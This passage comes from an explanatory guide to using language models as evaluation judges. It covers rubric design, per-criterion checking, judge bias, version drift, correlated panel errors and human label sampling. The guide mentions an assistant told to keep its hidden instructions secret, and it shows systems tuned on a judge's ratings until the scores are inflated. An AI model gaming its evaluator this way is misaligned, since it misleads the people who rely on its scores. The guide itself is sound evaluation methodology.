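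A small team can run a simpler test that needs no attacker model. The team takes ten answers that meet the law criterion, changes only the deadline in each from correct to wrong, and checks that the verdict changes. Then it rewords the original answers without changing what they say about the law and checks that the verdict stays the same. This is the two-part test that Chen and colleagues used on scientific claims, applied to one line of a rubric.

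### Locking the criteria, citing evidence and calibrating

A judge may read even a clear rubric slightly differently on each call, and it may be consistently stricter or more lenient than people. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RULERS, that addresses both problems. A model first turns the rubric into a checklist, with descriptions of the scale points and rules about evidence, and every call then uses this version unchanged. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites passages, which a program checks against the text where it can.

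For each quality, the method adds up the marks and divides by the maximum, which is twice the number of items. Marks of 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 on five items give 7/10 = 0.7. On a 1–5 scale, that becomes 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8, which rounds to 4.

The last step is calibration, using 200 texts that people have already scored. A regression combines the judge's scores for the separate qualities into one value, and the method then matches the distribution of these values to the distribution of the human scores. If people gave 80% of the calibration texts a 3 or less, only texts whose value falls in the top fifth get a 4 or 5. This matching corrects a judge that scores every text too high, but it can't correct the order if the judge ranks the texts wrongly.

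Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on student essays, essays by learners of English, summaries, and descriptions written from structured data. They used four judge models, all from 2024, and measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic corrects for chance agreement and weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. RULERS did best in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model. With GPT-4o mini on the student essays, it reached 0.71, compared with 0.46 for a prompt that showed the judge the rubric and asked for one score.

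That comparison favors RULERS because only RULERS had used the 200 human scores. When the researchers calibrated the simple prompt's scores in the same way, its agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.54. By this measure, calibration accounts for about a third of the gap on both sets of essays, and for slightly more than half on the summaries and data descriptions. The rest may come from the checklist and the evidence rules. Some may also come from the regression, which can be fitted to how people weigh several qualities, but the simple prompt gives it only one score.

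Hong and colleagues also removed the locked checklist, the evidence rules and the matching of distributions one at a time. Each removal lowered agreement on all four datasets, but most of the drops were small compared with their margins of error. On the student essays, removing the locked checklist lowered agreement from 0.71 to 0.68, with a standard error of 0.045. Each part probably helps, but it isn't clear how much.

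Locking a rubric can't fix vague wording. If a team gave RULERS the prompt to rate quality from 1 to 5, a model would pick one reading of "quality" and the judge would apply it to every answer. Only the human scores used for calibration could bring the results closer to what the team meant.

### Examples and complexity

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to rubrics for scoring student essays and models' responses to instructions. It used GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B as judges and measured their agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when judge and people rank the texts in the same order and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

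One change added background information and three scored examples, of high, middling and low quality. On the essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 qualities, by 0.05 on average. Agreement on spelling and other conventions rose from 0.36 to 0.47. Llama's average agreement barely changed. GPT-4o's scores also became more consistent with each other. On one essay question, the match between its scores for separate qualities and its overall scores rose from 0.76 to 0.84.

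Examples made little difference on the instruction task when the judge checked requirements one by one. Those examples came from other instructions with other requirements, whereas the essay examples answered the same question as the essay being judged. The tenancy team should therefore probably use examples about deposits to judge answers about deposits.

Huynh and colleagues also conclude that more complicated rubrics lower agreement between models and people. Agreement between GPT-4o's overall scores and people's was 0.44 on the essay question with the most complicated rubric, and 0.70 and 0.63 on two questions with simpler ones. Llama showed the same pattern. But the study compared different rubrics on different essays instead of simplifying one rubric, so the essays themselves may explain the difference. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence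 on examples.

### How accurately judges check one criterion

Splitting a rubric into small criteria helps only if the judge can check each one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark for testing whether judges can. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs one output with one criterion and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400.

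Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. A judge that marks every criterion as met gets 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on the research reports, with 94.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best on the coding records, with 89.4%. Human annotators scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records against the final agreed labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as trained people. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The choice of model mattered a good deal, as Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got 51.6% on the reports.

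Small error rates add up over a long checklist. If a judge is right 89.4% of the time on each of ten criteria, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right for only about a third of outputs.

Judges tended to err by accepting partial evidence as full success or by adding demands that weren't in the criterion. In one case, a coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys or mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but cited the rule. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge marked it as met because the assistant had kept the key secret.

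*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports a similar leniency. Three psychologists scored 100 records of agents at work, and the judge matched them exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items, each scored from 0 to 2. In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave 1 and the judge gave 2. The psychologists' scoring sheet has a rule that doubtful cases get the lower defensible score. A judge needs a rule like this as much as people do, and a general instruction to be strict doesn't replace it. Peng and colleagues found that a stricter prompt raised one model's accuracy on coding records by 12 points and lowered another's by 9.

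These figures apply to well-written criteria. Peng and colleagues started from rubrics that people had already checked, and still threw out about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some, for example, asked for the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. An informal rubric probably contains more such criteria, which may have no correct verdict.

### Many small criteria or one overall score

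Separate criteria show what went wrong with an answer, and the team can check each one against human labels. Zhu recommends reporting, for each checklist item, how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects an answer. One overall reliability figure could hide that a judge is very reliable on plain language but very unreliable on the law.

The benefit depends partly on asking about each criterion in its own call. People who rate several qualities at once tend to let their general impression influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion per call mainly for that reason. On the instruction task, Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.46 with separate calls but 0.17 when one call covered every requirement, because it then leaned heavily towards "yes". On RuVerBench's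 coding records, every model that Peng and colleagues tested this way lost accuracy once a call held four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Combining criteria made little difference on the research reports. Separate calls cost more, since four criteria for 1,000 answers take 4,000 calls, but a team can try both methods on a small sample first.

However, a list of criteria doesn't always match people's judgments better than one overall question. On the same instruction task, GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with people's overall scores at 0.54, compared with 0.46 for separate criteria. People's checklist results agreed with their own overall ratings at only 0.53. One likely reason is that the share of requirements met counts each requirement equally, while someone giving an overall rating may care much more about one than another. An overall score and a checklist total partly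 measure different things, so the team should decide which one it wants before asking which is more accurate.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it splits into parts. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had judges label how well a reference text supported an answer. On two sets of questions where a good answer had to be complete, splitting the answer into claims and checking each one was less accurate than a single overall judgment, for every judge. Checking an answer's claims can't reveal what the answer left out. On one of those sets, splitting the reference into claims and checking that the answer covered each one beat the overall judgment by 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points but used 28–29% more tokens. For spotting common misconceptions, splitting the answer worked as well as an overall judgment or better. With the tenancy rubric,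 the judge should therefore check each statement in the answer for legal accuracy and check that the answer covers each of the tenant's questions.

The team can also ask for an overall score in a separate call and read the answers where that score conflicts with the checklist. If an answer meets all four criteria but gets a low overall score, the rubric may be missing a criterion. The team should look for such answers before it freezes the rubric.

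## Choosing the judge model

After freezing its rubric, the tenancy team still needs a model to apply it. If the team uses the model it already pays for, it assumes the model is competent at judging tenancy answers, neutral between the two assistants, and unchanged from month to month. A judge can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. A model that is accurate on tenancy law may still give higher scores to answers written in its own style, and a neutral one may score the same answers lower after an update.

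### Which models serve as judges

Researchers have usually chosen a GPT model as the judge. In the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, GPT models served as judges in 36, Llama models in eight, Claude models in six and Gemini models in four. In 43 of the studies, the judge was a general-purpose model with no medical specialization.

Individual papers from 2026 show more variety. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, with prompts adapted from earlier work. Its researchers cite those prompts' good agreement with people in the earlier work, which in one case used a different judge model. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, pairs GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) adds DeepSeek V4 Pro to the same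 pair. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (November 2026) uses the small Claude Haiku 4.5 for all three of its measurements, and its researchers compared the judge with human annotators on each. Older GPT models are also still in use. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which compares 21 judges on measures such as position bias and kappa, puts GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 in its tier of widely deployed judges.

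### Ten models on the same items

Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran the most thorough test of how much these choices matter, and its results support both sides. The test compared ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and several open-weight models.

In one part, the judges rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences each. Every model used three prompts, from a bare instruction to a long guide with examples, and four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100. That makes 120 judge designs per task. The researchers converted every score to the 1-to-7 scale and measured bias, which is the judge's average score minus the average human score.

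The bias averaged only 0.11 points, and only 7% of designs were off by more than 0.3. Errors on single sentences were larger, because over-ratings and under-ratings cancel out in the average. Judges' scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.37 points on sentiment, and by more than 0.5 points in 83% of the toxicity designs. Still, the judges were much closer to human scores than two widely used toxicity classifiers, which under-rated toxicity by 0.82 and 1.03 points.

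The choice of scale and model mattered a good deal more. Changing only the scale moved a judge's toxicity bias by as much as 0.93 points. Most of this came from the −3 to 3 scale, probably because a zero in the middle looks like "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". Among the other scales, the largest shift was 0.29. Changing only the model moved the bias by up to 0.53.

In the rating tasks, changing the scale moved bias by an average of 0.13 points, changing the model by 0.11 and changing the prompt by 0.10. These averages don't quite support Vaugrante and Hagendorff's conclusion that the model is the main source of variation, though the conclusion does hold for toxicity once the −3 to 3 scale is left out. Across the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, five different models came first on sentiment and six on toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first on toxicity in four of these combinations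 and ninth in two. But most of the judges were nearly equally good, so these changes in rank often reflect tiny differences.

In the other part, judges were given the correct answers to 600 very hard exam questions and decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were correct. The 60 judge designs combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Reasoning effort made almost no difference to accuracy.

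The kinds of mistakes varied much more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false positives, meaning wrong answers it accepted. Changing the model moved leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. The published figures for the two models at the extremes imply these counts:

| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 95.6% |
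| Errors in 3,600 verdicts | 214 | 158 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 208 | 65 |
| Correct answers rejected | 6 | 93 |
| Leniency | 97.2% | 41.1% |
| Effect on the measured share of correct answers | +5.6 points | −0.8 points |

Both judges made few errors, and the 56-point gap is in the mix of those errors. The gap still matters because the same answers would get a success rate 6.4 points higher from Gemini 3.7 Flash than from GPT-5.6 Terra. If two labs each tested a model using a different one of these judges, a difference of that size between their results could come entirely from the judges.

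Longer prompts made judges stricter but not more accurate. From the shortest prompt to the longest, wrongly accepted answers fell from about 330 to 249 out of 12,000 verdicts, while wrongly rejected ones rose from about 76 to 226. Leniency, the share of errors that were wrong acceptances, fell from 81.3% to 52.4%.

The 96.5% probably overstates how often the judges were right, because the labels came partly from the judges. Whenever at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed on an answer, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth. That settled 553 of the 600 answers. The vote was unanimous on 429 of those, so every judge was counted as right, even if all of them had made the same mistake. The researchers resolved the other 47 by hand, and on those the judges were right only 64.4% of the time. The judges were also given the correct answer, which the tenancy team's judge won't have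 for questions like whether an answer names a useful next step.

### Bigger and newer judges

Replacing a distrusted judge with a larger or newer model may not improve the judging. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested such upgrades on fixed sets of responses, using four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. It compared each model with the next size or release on three sets of paired answers, making 18 comparisons. Only two showed a statistically significant gain after correction for the number of tests, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) and the next (4 billion).

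Whether larger models judged better depended on the data. On LLMBar, a set of response pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 67.8% for the largest, with 32 billion parameters. On PandaLM, a broader set of instructions, it fell from 77.9% to 76.9%. Successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points. A test of this size could miss a small gain, and MiniMax trained these models mainly to work as agents, so the result doesn't mean that upgrades are useless in general.

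No judge did best on all four datasets in the study. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar with 90.0%, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM with 85.7%, and Xiaomi's mimo-v2-pro on votes from Chatbot Arena with 74.2%. A team that chooses a judge by reputation or by its score on one benchmark could easily pick the second- or third-best model for its own task. The difference may not matter much, but the team would have to test a few models to find out.

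### Severity and version changes

Two judges can rank answers equally well and still give very different scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models from four companies grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, three times each. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any data.

All twelve judges' scores correlated similarly with the human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56. But on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points higher than people did on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Correlation doesn't measure this 219-point difference, because subtracting 200 from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

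The human grades came from practice websites that don't identify their graders, so it isn't certain that Sonnet 4.6 was too harsh rather than the graders too generous. The differences between the judges don't depend on those grades. On English school essays that two trained people had each graded, the two differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while eleven LLM judges differed by 15% to 33%. After adjusting for the wider spread expected from eleven graders than from two, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human graders'.

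New versions of the same model line also changed the scores:

| Version change | Average shift on the 1,000-point scale |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school graded one class with Sonnet 4.5 and an equally good class with Sonnet 4.6, the second class would score 133 points lower. Schools can't always keep using the old version. The provider cut off Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 midway through the study, so the study has no Sonnet 4 scores for the English essays.

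Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays under both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, for Opus, needed about 100 essays. Human grades for 100 essays were also enough to estimate a judge's average offset. Subtracting that offset lowered the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which no single offset can fix. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays that people had passed, measured as a share of the full set. After the correction, that share fell to 10%, but Nova Lite then passed 16% of the full set that people had failed.

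If the tenancy team scores both assistants with the same version of the same judge, a constant offset in severity cancels out. The offset matters when the team compares this month's scores with last month's, or requires an average of at least 4 before launch. But severity isn't always constant. On two of the four sets of English essays, judges were harsher on better essays, which would shrink the measured gap between a good assistant and a mediocre one. On another set, judges were harsher on worse essays.

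### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or by related models. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*: language models assign high probability to text that resembles their own, and seem to treat that familiarity as quality. Hiding which model wrote an answer wouldn't prevent this, because the style would still be visible.

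Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may actually be better. If a GPT judge prefers the GPT-based assistant in 60% of pairs, the team needs to know how often people prefer it. If people prefer it in 58% of pairs, there is little sign of bias. Zheng and colleagues used this comparison for their early estimates of self-preference in GPT-4 and Claude-v1. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect a similar bias in Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was unusually lenient towards answers from another Gemini model. But all the answers in their test came from that model, so the judge may be lenient in general.

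Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better data in *LEXRUBRIC*, although they weren't studying self-preference. Their benchmark has 649 Chinese legal questions and 12,337 yes-or-no criteria written by legal experts. They scored 18 models with Qwen3.6-27B as the main judge, then again with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were also among the 18 models, so each graded its own answers.

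As a judge, Kimi K2.6 gave lower scores than Qwen3.6-27B. Among the 14 strong models, it lowered its own score the least, by 7.4 points, compared with 8.7 to 12.9 for the others. GLM-5.1 did not show this pattern. It lowered its own score by 3.3 points, more than it lowered the score of any of the top four models. Any self-preference here amounts to a point or two, which would matter only between nearly tied models. Narrow criteria like these probably leave less room for a judge's preferences than asking which answer is better.

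The simplest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to any of the systems it scores, but such a judge can be less accurate. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the twelve models under test, as the judge in its pilot. It then added a judge from an unrelated family, Microsoft's phi4-mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters. Neither judge was right often enough on the disputed answers for its verdicts to be treated as the truth.

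### Building and grading with the same model

A more serious problem arises when a team uses the same model to improve a system and then to grade it. Suppose the tenancy team has its assistant write five drafts, then uses one judge both to choose the best draft and to score it. If the judge penalizes invented deadlines too lightly, it will choose drafts that contain them and then give those drafts high scores. The same can happen when a team trains an assistant on a judge's scores or rewrites the assistant's prompt until the scores go up.

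Dietz and colleagues demonstrated the effect with search systems from TREC, an annual evaluation of information retrieval. Both people and UMBRELA, an open-source toolkit that uses a language model to label documents, had rated how relevant each passage was to each question. For the 60 best systems, the two sets of ratings produced similar rankings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.84, meaning that the rankings disagreed about which system was better in roughly 8% of pairs.

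The researchers then reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's ratings and evaluated the systems again. The reordering improved the results according to the human ratings, so a judge can be useful for building a system. But UMBRELA's ratings were now a poor guide to which system was best. They differed from the human ratings on which system was better in 18% of pairs of systems, and tau fell to 0.63, or 0.44 among the top 20. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's ratings but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human ratings.

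This is an extreme case, because the systems used the same ratings they were later graded on. Weaker forms may be harder to notice. One system in the evaluation already had a built-in language-model evaluator, and it scored 0.81 by UMBRELA's ratings but 0.63 by human ratings. A team that builds with one judge should grade with another, or preferably with people, since two language models may share some blind spots.

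### Panels and shared errors

Since any single judge may be biased, one remedy is to use several, as Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to Vaugrante and Hagendorff's description of that work, a panel of smaller models from different families agreed with people more closely than one large judge did, showed less self-preference and cost much less.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results also support using panels of judges. Averaging the scores of three judges that used different models cut the bias by 37% on sentiment and 35% on toxicity when the prompts and scales could also differ, and by 28% and 19% when all three used the same prompt and scale. Adding the second judge helped most, and judges beyond the third added little. Averaging works here because some models rate too high and others too low. The original bias was small, so these reductions amount to a few hundredths of a point.

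A panel of judges that votes on whether answers are right or wrong is more accurate than a single judge only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%. If all three always fail on the same items, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

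Real panels can be close to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated ρ, the correlation between votes' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. For panels made up of repeated votes by one model, ρ on LLMBar was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. The study then predicted panel accuracy by assuming that the chance of a correct vote varies between items, following a beta distribution whose spread depends on ρ. For three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with ρ = 0.7, this method predicts 80.5% accuracy, hardly better than one judge. Its predictions for the real panels were always within two percentage points of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine.

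Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent. *SciIntBench* suggests why. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human consensus on 9.2% of a sample of responses, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 8.5%. If those errors were independent, the two judges would disagree with each other on at least 16% of responses. In the full benchmark, they disagreed on 3.7%. The sample differs from the full benchmark, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Models from competing companies seem to deviate from people mostly on the same responses, either because they make the same mistakes or because they read the rubric in the same way.

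Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that three judges agreed on the accuracy of 89.4% of answers on average, and treats this as a sign of reliability. It does show that swapping one of those judges for another would change few verdicts. But Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data have the same gaps in their knowledge, and that agreement figures don't show whether judges are accurate or share the same ignorance. If most places give landlords 30 days to return a deposit, three models from three companies might all accept 30 days as the answer for a tenant whose landlord has 45. Giving the judges a summary of the local law would do more to prevent that than adding a fourth model.

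A panel of judges is still useful when the main worry is that one judge favours models from its own family. Dietz and colleagues suggest dropping the vote of any judge related to the system it is scoring. The team can also use disagreements between judges to decide which answers to read first.

### When the ranking survives

Using one default judge is often reasonable, because researchers often want to know only which system is better, and the answer tends to stay the same when the judge changes. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) had GPT-4o assess finance papers and found that its ratings of correctness helped predict which papers top journals would publish, while its ratings of originality and significance did not. The results followed the same pattern with GPT-5.

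LexRubric gives the strongest evidence that changing the judge has little effect on how models rank. Replacing its main judge with any of the other three reversed the order of only one or two of the 153 pairs formed by its 18 models (Kendall's tau of 0.974 to 0.987). Some of those pairs were easy to rank, since four weak models scored below 20% and the other 14 scored above 56%. But even among the 91 pairs of strong models, no replacement judge reversed more than two. The scores were less stable than the rankings, as Kimi K2.6 scored the strong models 7 to 13 points lower than the main judge did.

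Individual verdicts were much less reliable than the ranking. Three legal experts checked answers from six of the models to 50 questions, and the main judge agreed with them on 79.4% of criteria, with an average kappa of 0.589. A ranking can still be reliable with that many disagreements because each model's score combines verdicts on thousands of criteria, so errors that affect all models alike largely cancel out. Errors that favour one system don't cancel out and can reverse the ranking.

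The ranking is also least reliable when models score close together, which is when researchers are most likely to need it. The top two models were 0.09 points apart, and their order reversed with GLM-5.1 as judge. With GPT-5 as judge, GLM-5.1 went from leading Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.8 points to trailing it by 3.2. If the tenancy team's two assistants are about equally good, the choice of judge could decide which one wins.

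The main judge's ranking matched the experts' rankings less closely than it matched those of the other language models. Its average tau with the experts was 0.800, so the judge and an expert ordered about one pair in ten differently. That figure is rough because it is based on six models and 50 questions. Legal experts also disagree with each other. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing, describes a benchmark on which three reviewers of German case solutions had a single-rater reliability of 0.63, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Some of the gap between the judge and the experts may come from inconsistency among the experts.

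## Collecting human labels to check the judge

The tenancy team can find out how often its judge is wrong by having people score some of the same answers. Researchers call these scores human reference labels. Collecting them mostly takes time. At three minutes an answer, one person needs five hours to label 100. How well the labels measure the judge's accuracy depends on which answers people read, which instructions they follow and whether they have already seen the judge's scores.

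### Which answers to label

Suppose the team has 1,000 answers to score, 500 from each assistant. The labelled sample should come from those 1,000, because a judge's error rate depends on the kinds of mistakes the answers contain. A judge that can't spot a wrong deadline will look accurate on old demonstration questions if every deadline in the answers is right.

Even a random sample from the right set of answers can include too few passes or too few fails. If the judge marked the law criterion "not met" in 100 of the 1,000 answers, a random sample of 100 will contain only about ten of those, which is not enough to show whether the judge fails answers unfairly. The team can instead sample each assistant's passes and fails separately.

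Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, sampled in a similar way. Five language models had written 3,560 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. The researchers chose 60 for people to rate, twelve from each model, to cover interviewers and teachers, short and long remarks, and complete and broken-off sentences.

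If the team deliberately samples more fails than a random draw would contain, it has to weight the results to estimate overall agreement. Suppose it labels 50 answers that the judge passed and 50 that the judge failed, and people agree with 48 of the passes and 35 of the fails. The raw agreement is 83%. But the judge passed 90% of all the answers, so the estimate for the full set is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 70% = 93.4%. The team should also report the two separate rates, because the combined figure doesn't show that people disagreed with 30% of the judge's fails.

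### Using the same rubric and hiding the judge's scores

At least two people should label each answer independently. With only one, the team can't separate the judge's errors from that person's quirks. In the study by Han and colleagues, three people rated each interpretation. A single rater's scores had a reliability of about 0.5 out of 1, compared with about 0.75 for the average of all three. It also helps if one rater had no part in writing the rubric, because the person who wrote it may fill its gaps from memory without noticing.

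The raters should apply the same rubric as the judge. In Han and colleagues' study, the rubrics differed, which makes the results hard to interpret. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used ready-made criteria from Amazon's Bedrock service, including faithfulness, correctness and coherence. The human raters scored accuracy of interpretation, preservation of nuance, and coherence. When an interviewer said "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The human raters gave this interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5. The judge gave it the equivalent of 2 out of 5 for faithfulness, because it added something the speaker hadn't explicitly said. The judge may have applied its criterion correctly, in which case the scores differ because the judge and the raters were measuring different things.

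People and the judge differed even on coherence, the criterion they seemed to share. People took it to mean a clear, well-formed sentence that suited the context. The judge mostly checked for contradictions, found almost none, and gave 59 of the 60 interpretations full marks. A team that gets low agreement from a comparison like this can't tell whether to change the model, the prompt or neither.

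Raters shouldn't see the judge's scores or explanations, or know which assistant wrote an answer. They also shouldn't see each other's labels until both have finished. Then they can discuss the answers they disagreed on and settle on a final label for each. The team should keep the original labels so it can measure how often two careful people differ.

If the labels reveal a fault in the judge, the team will want to rewrite the prompt. As with the rubric, the answers used for rewriting can't also serve as the test, so the team should set aside a test set before it adjusts anything. Suppose a team tries five prompts, each of which would agree with people on 85% of answers in the long run. On a sample of 40 answers, the best of the five will reach about 91% on average by luck alone, if the prompts make independent errors.

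In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to help extract information from research papers. They refined their prompts on 26 papers, tested the final version on 125 others, and reported the model's results only for questions it had answered with more than 75% accuracy in the test. If a team changes its prompt again after seeing the test result, it needs new test answers.

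### What sample size buys

Suppose the judge matches the final human label on 90 of 100 randomly drawn answers. The true rate for all 1,000 could be somewhat higher or lower, and a Wilson interval gives a plausible range. If *p* is the share of matches, *n* is the number of answers and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

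With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, this is (0.9192 ± 0.0619) ÷ 1.0384, or about 83% to 94%. The same 90% agreement means much less in a small sample:

| Matches | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |

Labeling four times as many answers makes the interval about half as wide. A simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives nearly the same result for large samples but puts the upper end for 18 of 20 at 103%.

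The first row matters because teams often want to know how well the judge does on a subgroup. If only 20 of the 100 labelled answers are about eviction and the judge matches the human labels on 18 of them, it could be wrong about eviction 30% of the time or almost never. Even if all 20 matched, a true match rate as low as 84% would still be plausible.

A hundred labels are enough to reveal a bad judge, but often too few to show that the judge treats both assistants equally. With 50 answers from each assistant, each agreement rate has a confidence interval about 17 points wide. If the assistants' scores differ by only a few points, the judge's bias towards one of them could account for the difference, and the sample probably wouldn't reveal it.

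The formula also assumes that the labels are independent. Judging 25 answers on four criteria produces 100 verdicts, but if the judge misreads one answer, it may get all four verdicts on that answer wrong. Those 100 verdicts carry less information than one verdict on each of 100 answers, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests.

### Asking for a score and asking for approval

Papers often summarise a human check as one percentage, but the tasks behind these percentages can be very different. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents DualGraph, an AI system that searches the web and writes long research reports. GPT-4.1 judged the reports criterion by criterion. To check the judge, five people with research experience reviewed its scores and reasoning on ten reports, covering 254 criteria. They marked each score as reasonable or unreasonable, and 97.5%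 of their 1,270 verdicts were "reasonable".

The psychologists who checked the judge in *Agent-ValueBench* scored 100 records without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's scores exactly matched 91.8% of the psychologists' item scores.

Although 97.5% is higher than 91.8%, it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was the better judge. A rater's approval shows only that a score is defensible, and several different scores for the same report may be defensible. Suppose a judge scores out of ten and always gives one point more than the rater would. The rater might still call every score reasonable, so approval would be 100% and exact agreement would be 0%.

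Raters are also more likely to approve a score when they see the judge's reasoning. They tend to check a fluent explanation for a high score instead of forming an independent view, and may never look for what the judge missed. Agent-ValueBench's psychologists had to choose a score first, so their labels could show that the judge tended to give a 2 where they gave a 1. Raters who saw the 2 with a sensible reason for it might well have accepted it.

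The published counts from Shi and colleagues' check suggest that their raters rarely challenged the judge. The five raters objected 32 times in total, across 29 of the 254 criteria, so nearly all of those 29 criteria drew an objection from only one rater. A majority could have rejected the judge's score on at most one criterion. People who score long reports independently seldom agree this closely, so the near-unanimity probably owes a lot to the question the raters were asked, though the judge may really have been that good.

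The samples also differ. All 254 criteria came from ten reports, five by DualGraph and five by OpenAI's research system, so the check provides little evidence about how the judge scores the other systems in the comparison. DualGraph's best overall score was 53.08, against 52.54 for Google's Gemini system. People found the judge's scores reasonable, but that doesn't establish that the judge can measure a gap of half a point. Agent-ValueBench's check covered more material, but the benchmark tested 14 models, so the 100 records checked average about seven per model.

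Shi and colleagues' design does show that the judge's scores weren't absurd. The judge's reasoning can also be useful once the tenancy team's raters have recorded their own labels. They can read its explanation wherever it disagreed with them, and sometimes the explanation will point out a wrong deadline that both raters missed. The team can then correct the final label, as long as it also reports how often the judge matched the labels the raters gave before seeing its reasoning.

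### When more than one label is defensible

Blind raters with a clear rubric may still disagree because the answer is borderline. For example, if an answer mentions "small claims" without explaining it, a careful rater could accept either verdict on whether the answer uses plain language. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing raters to choose one label in such cases can lead a team to pick the wrong judge.

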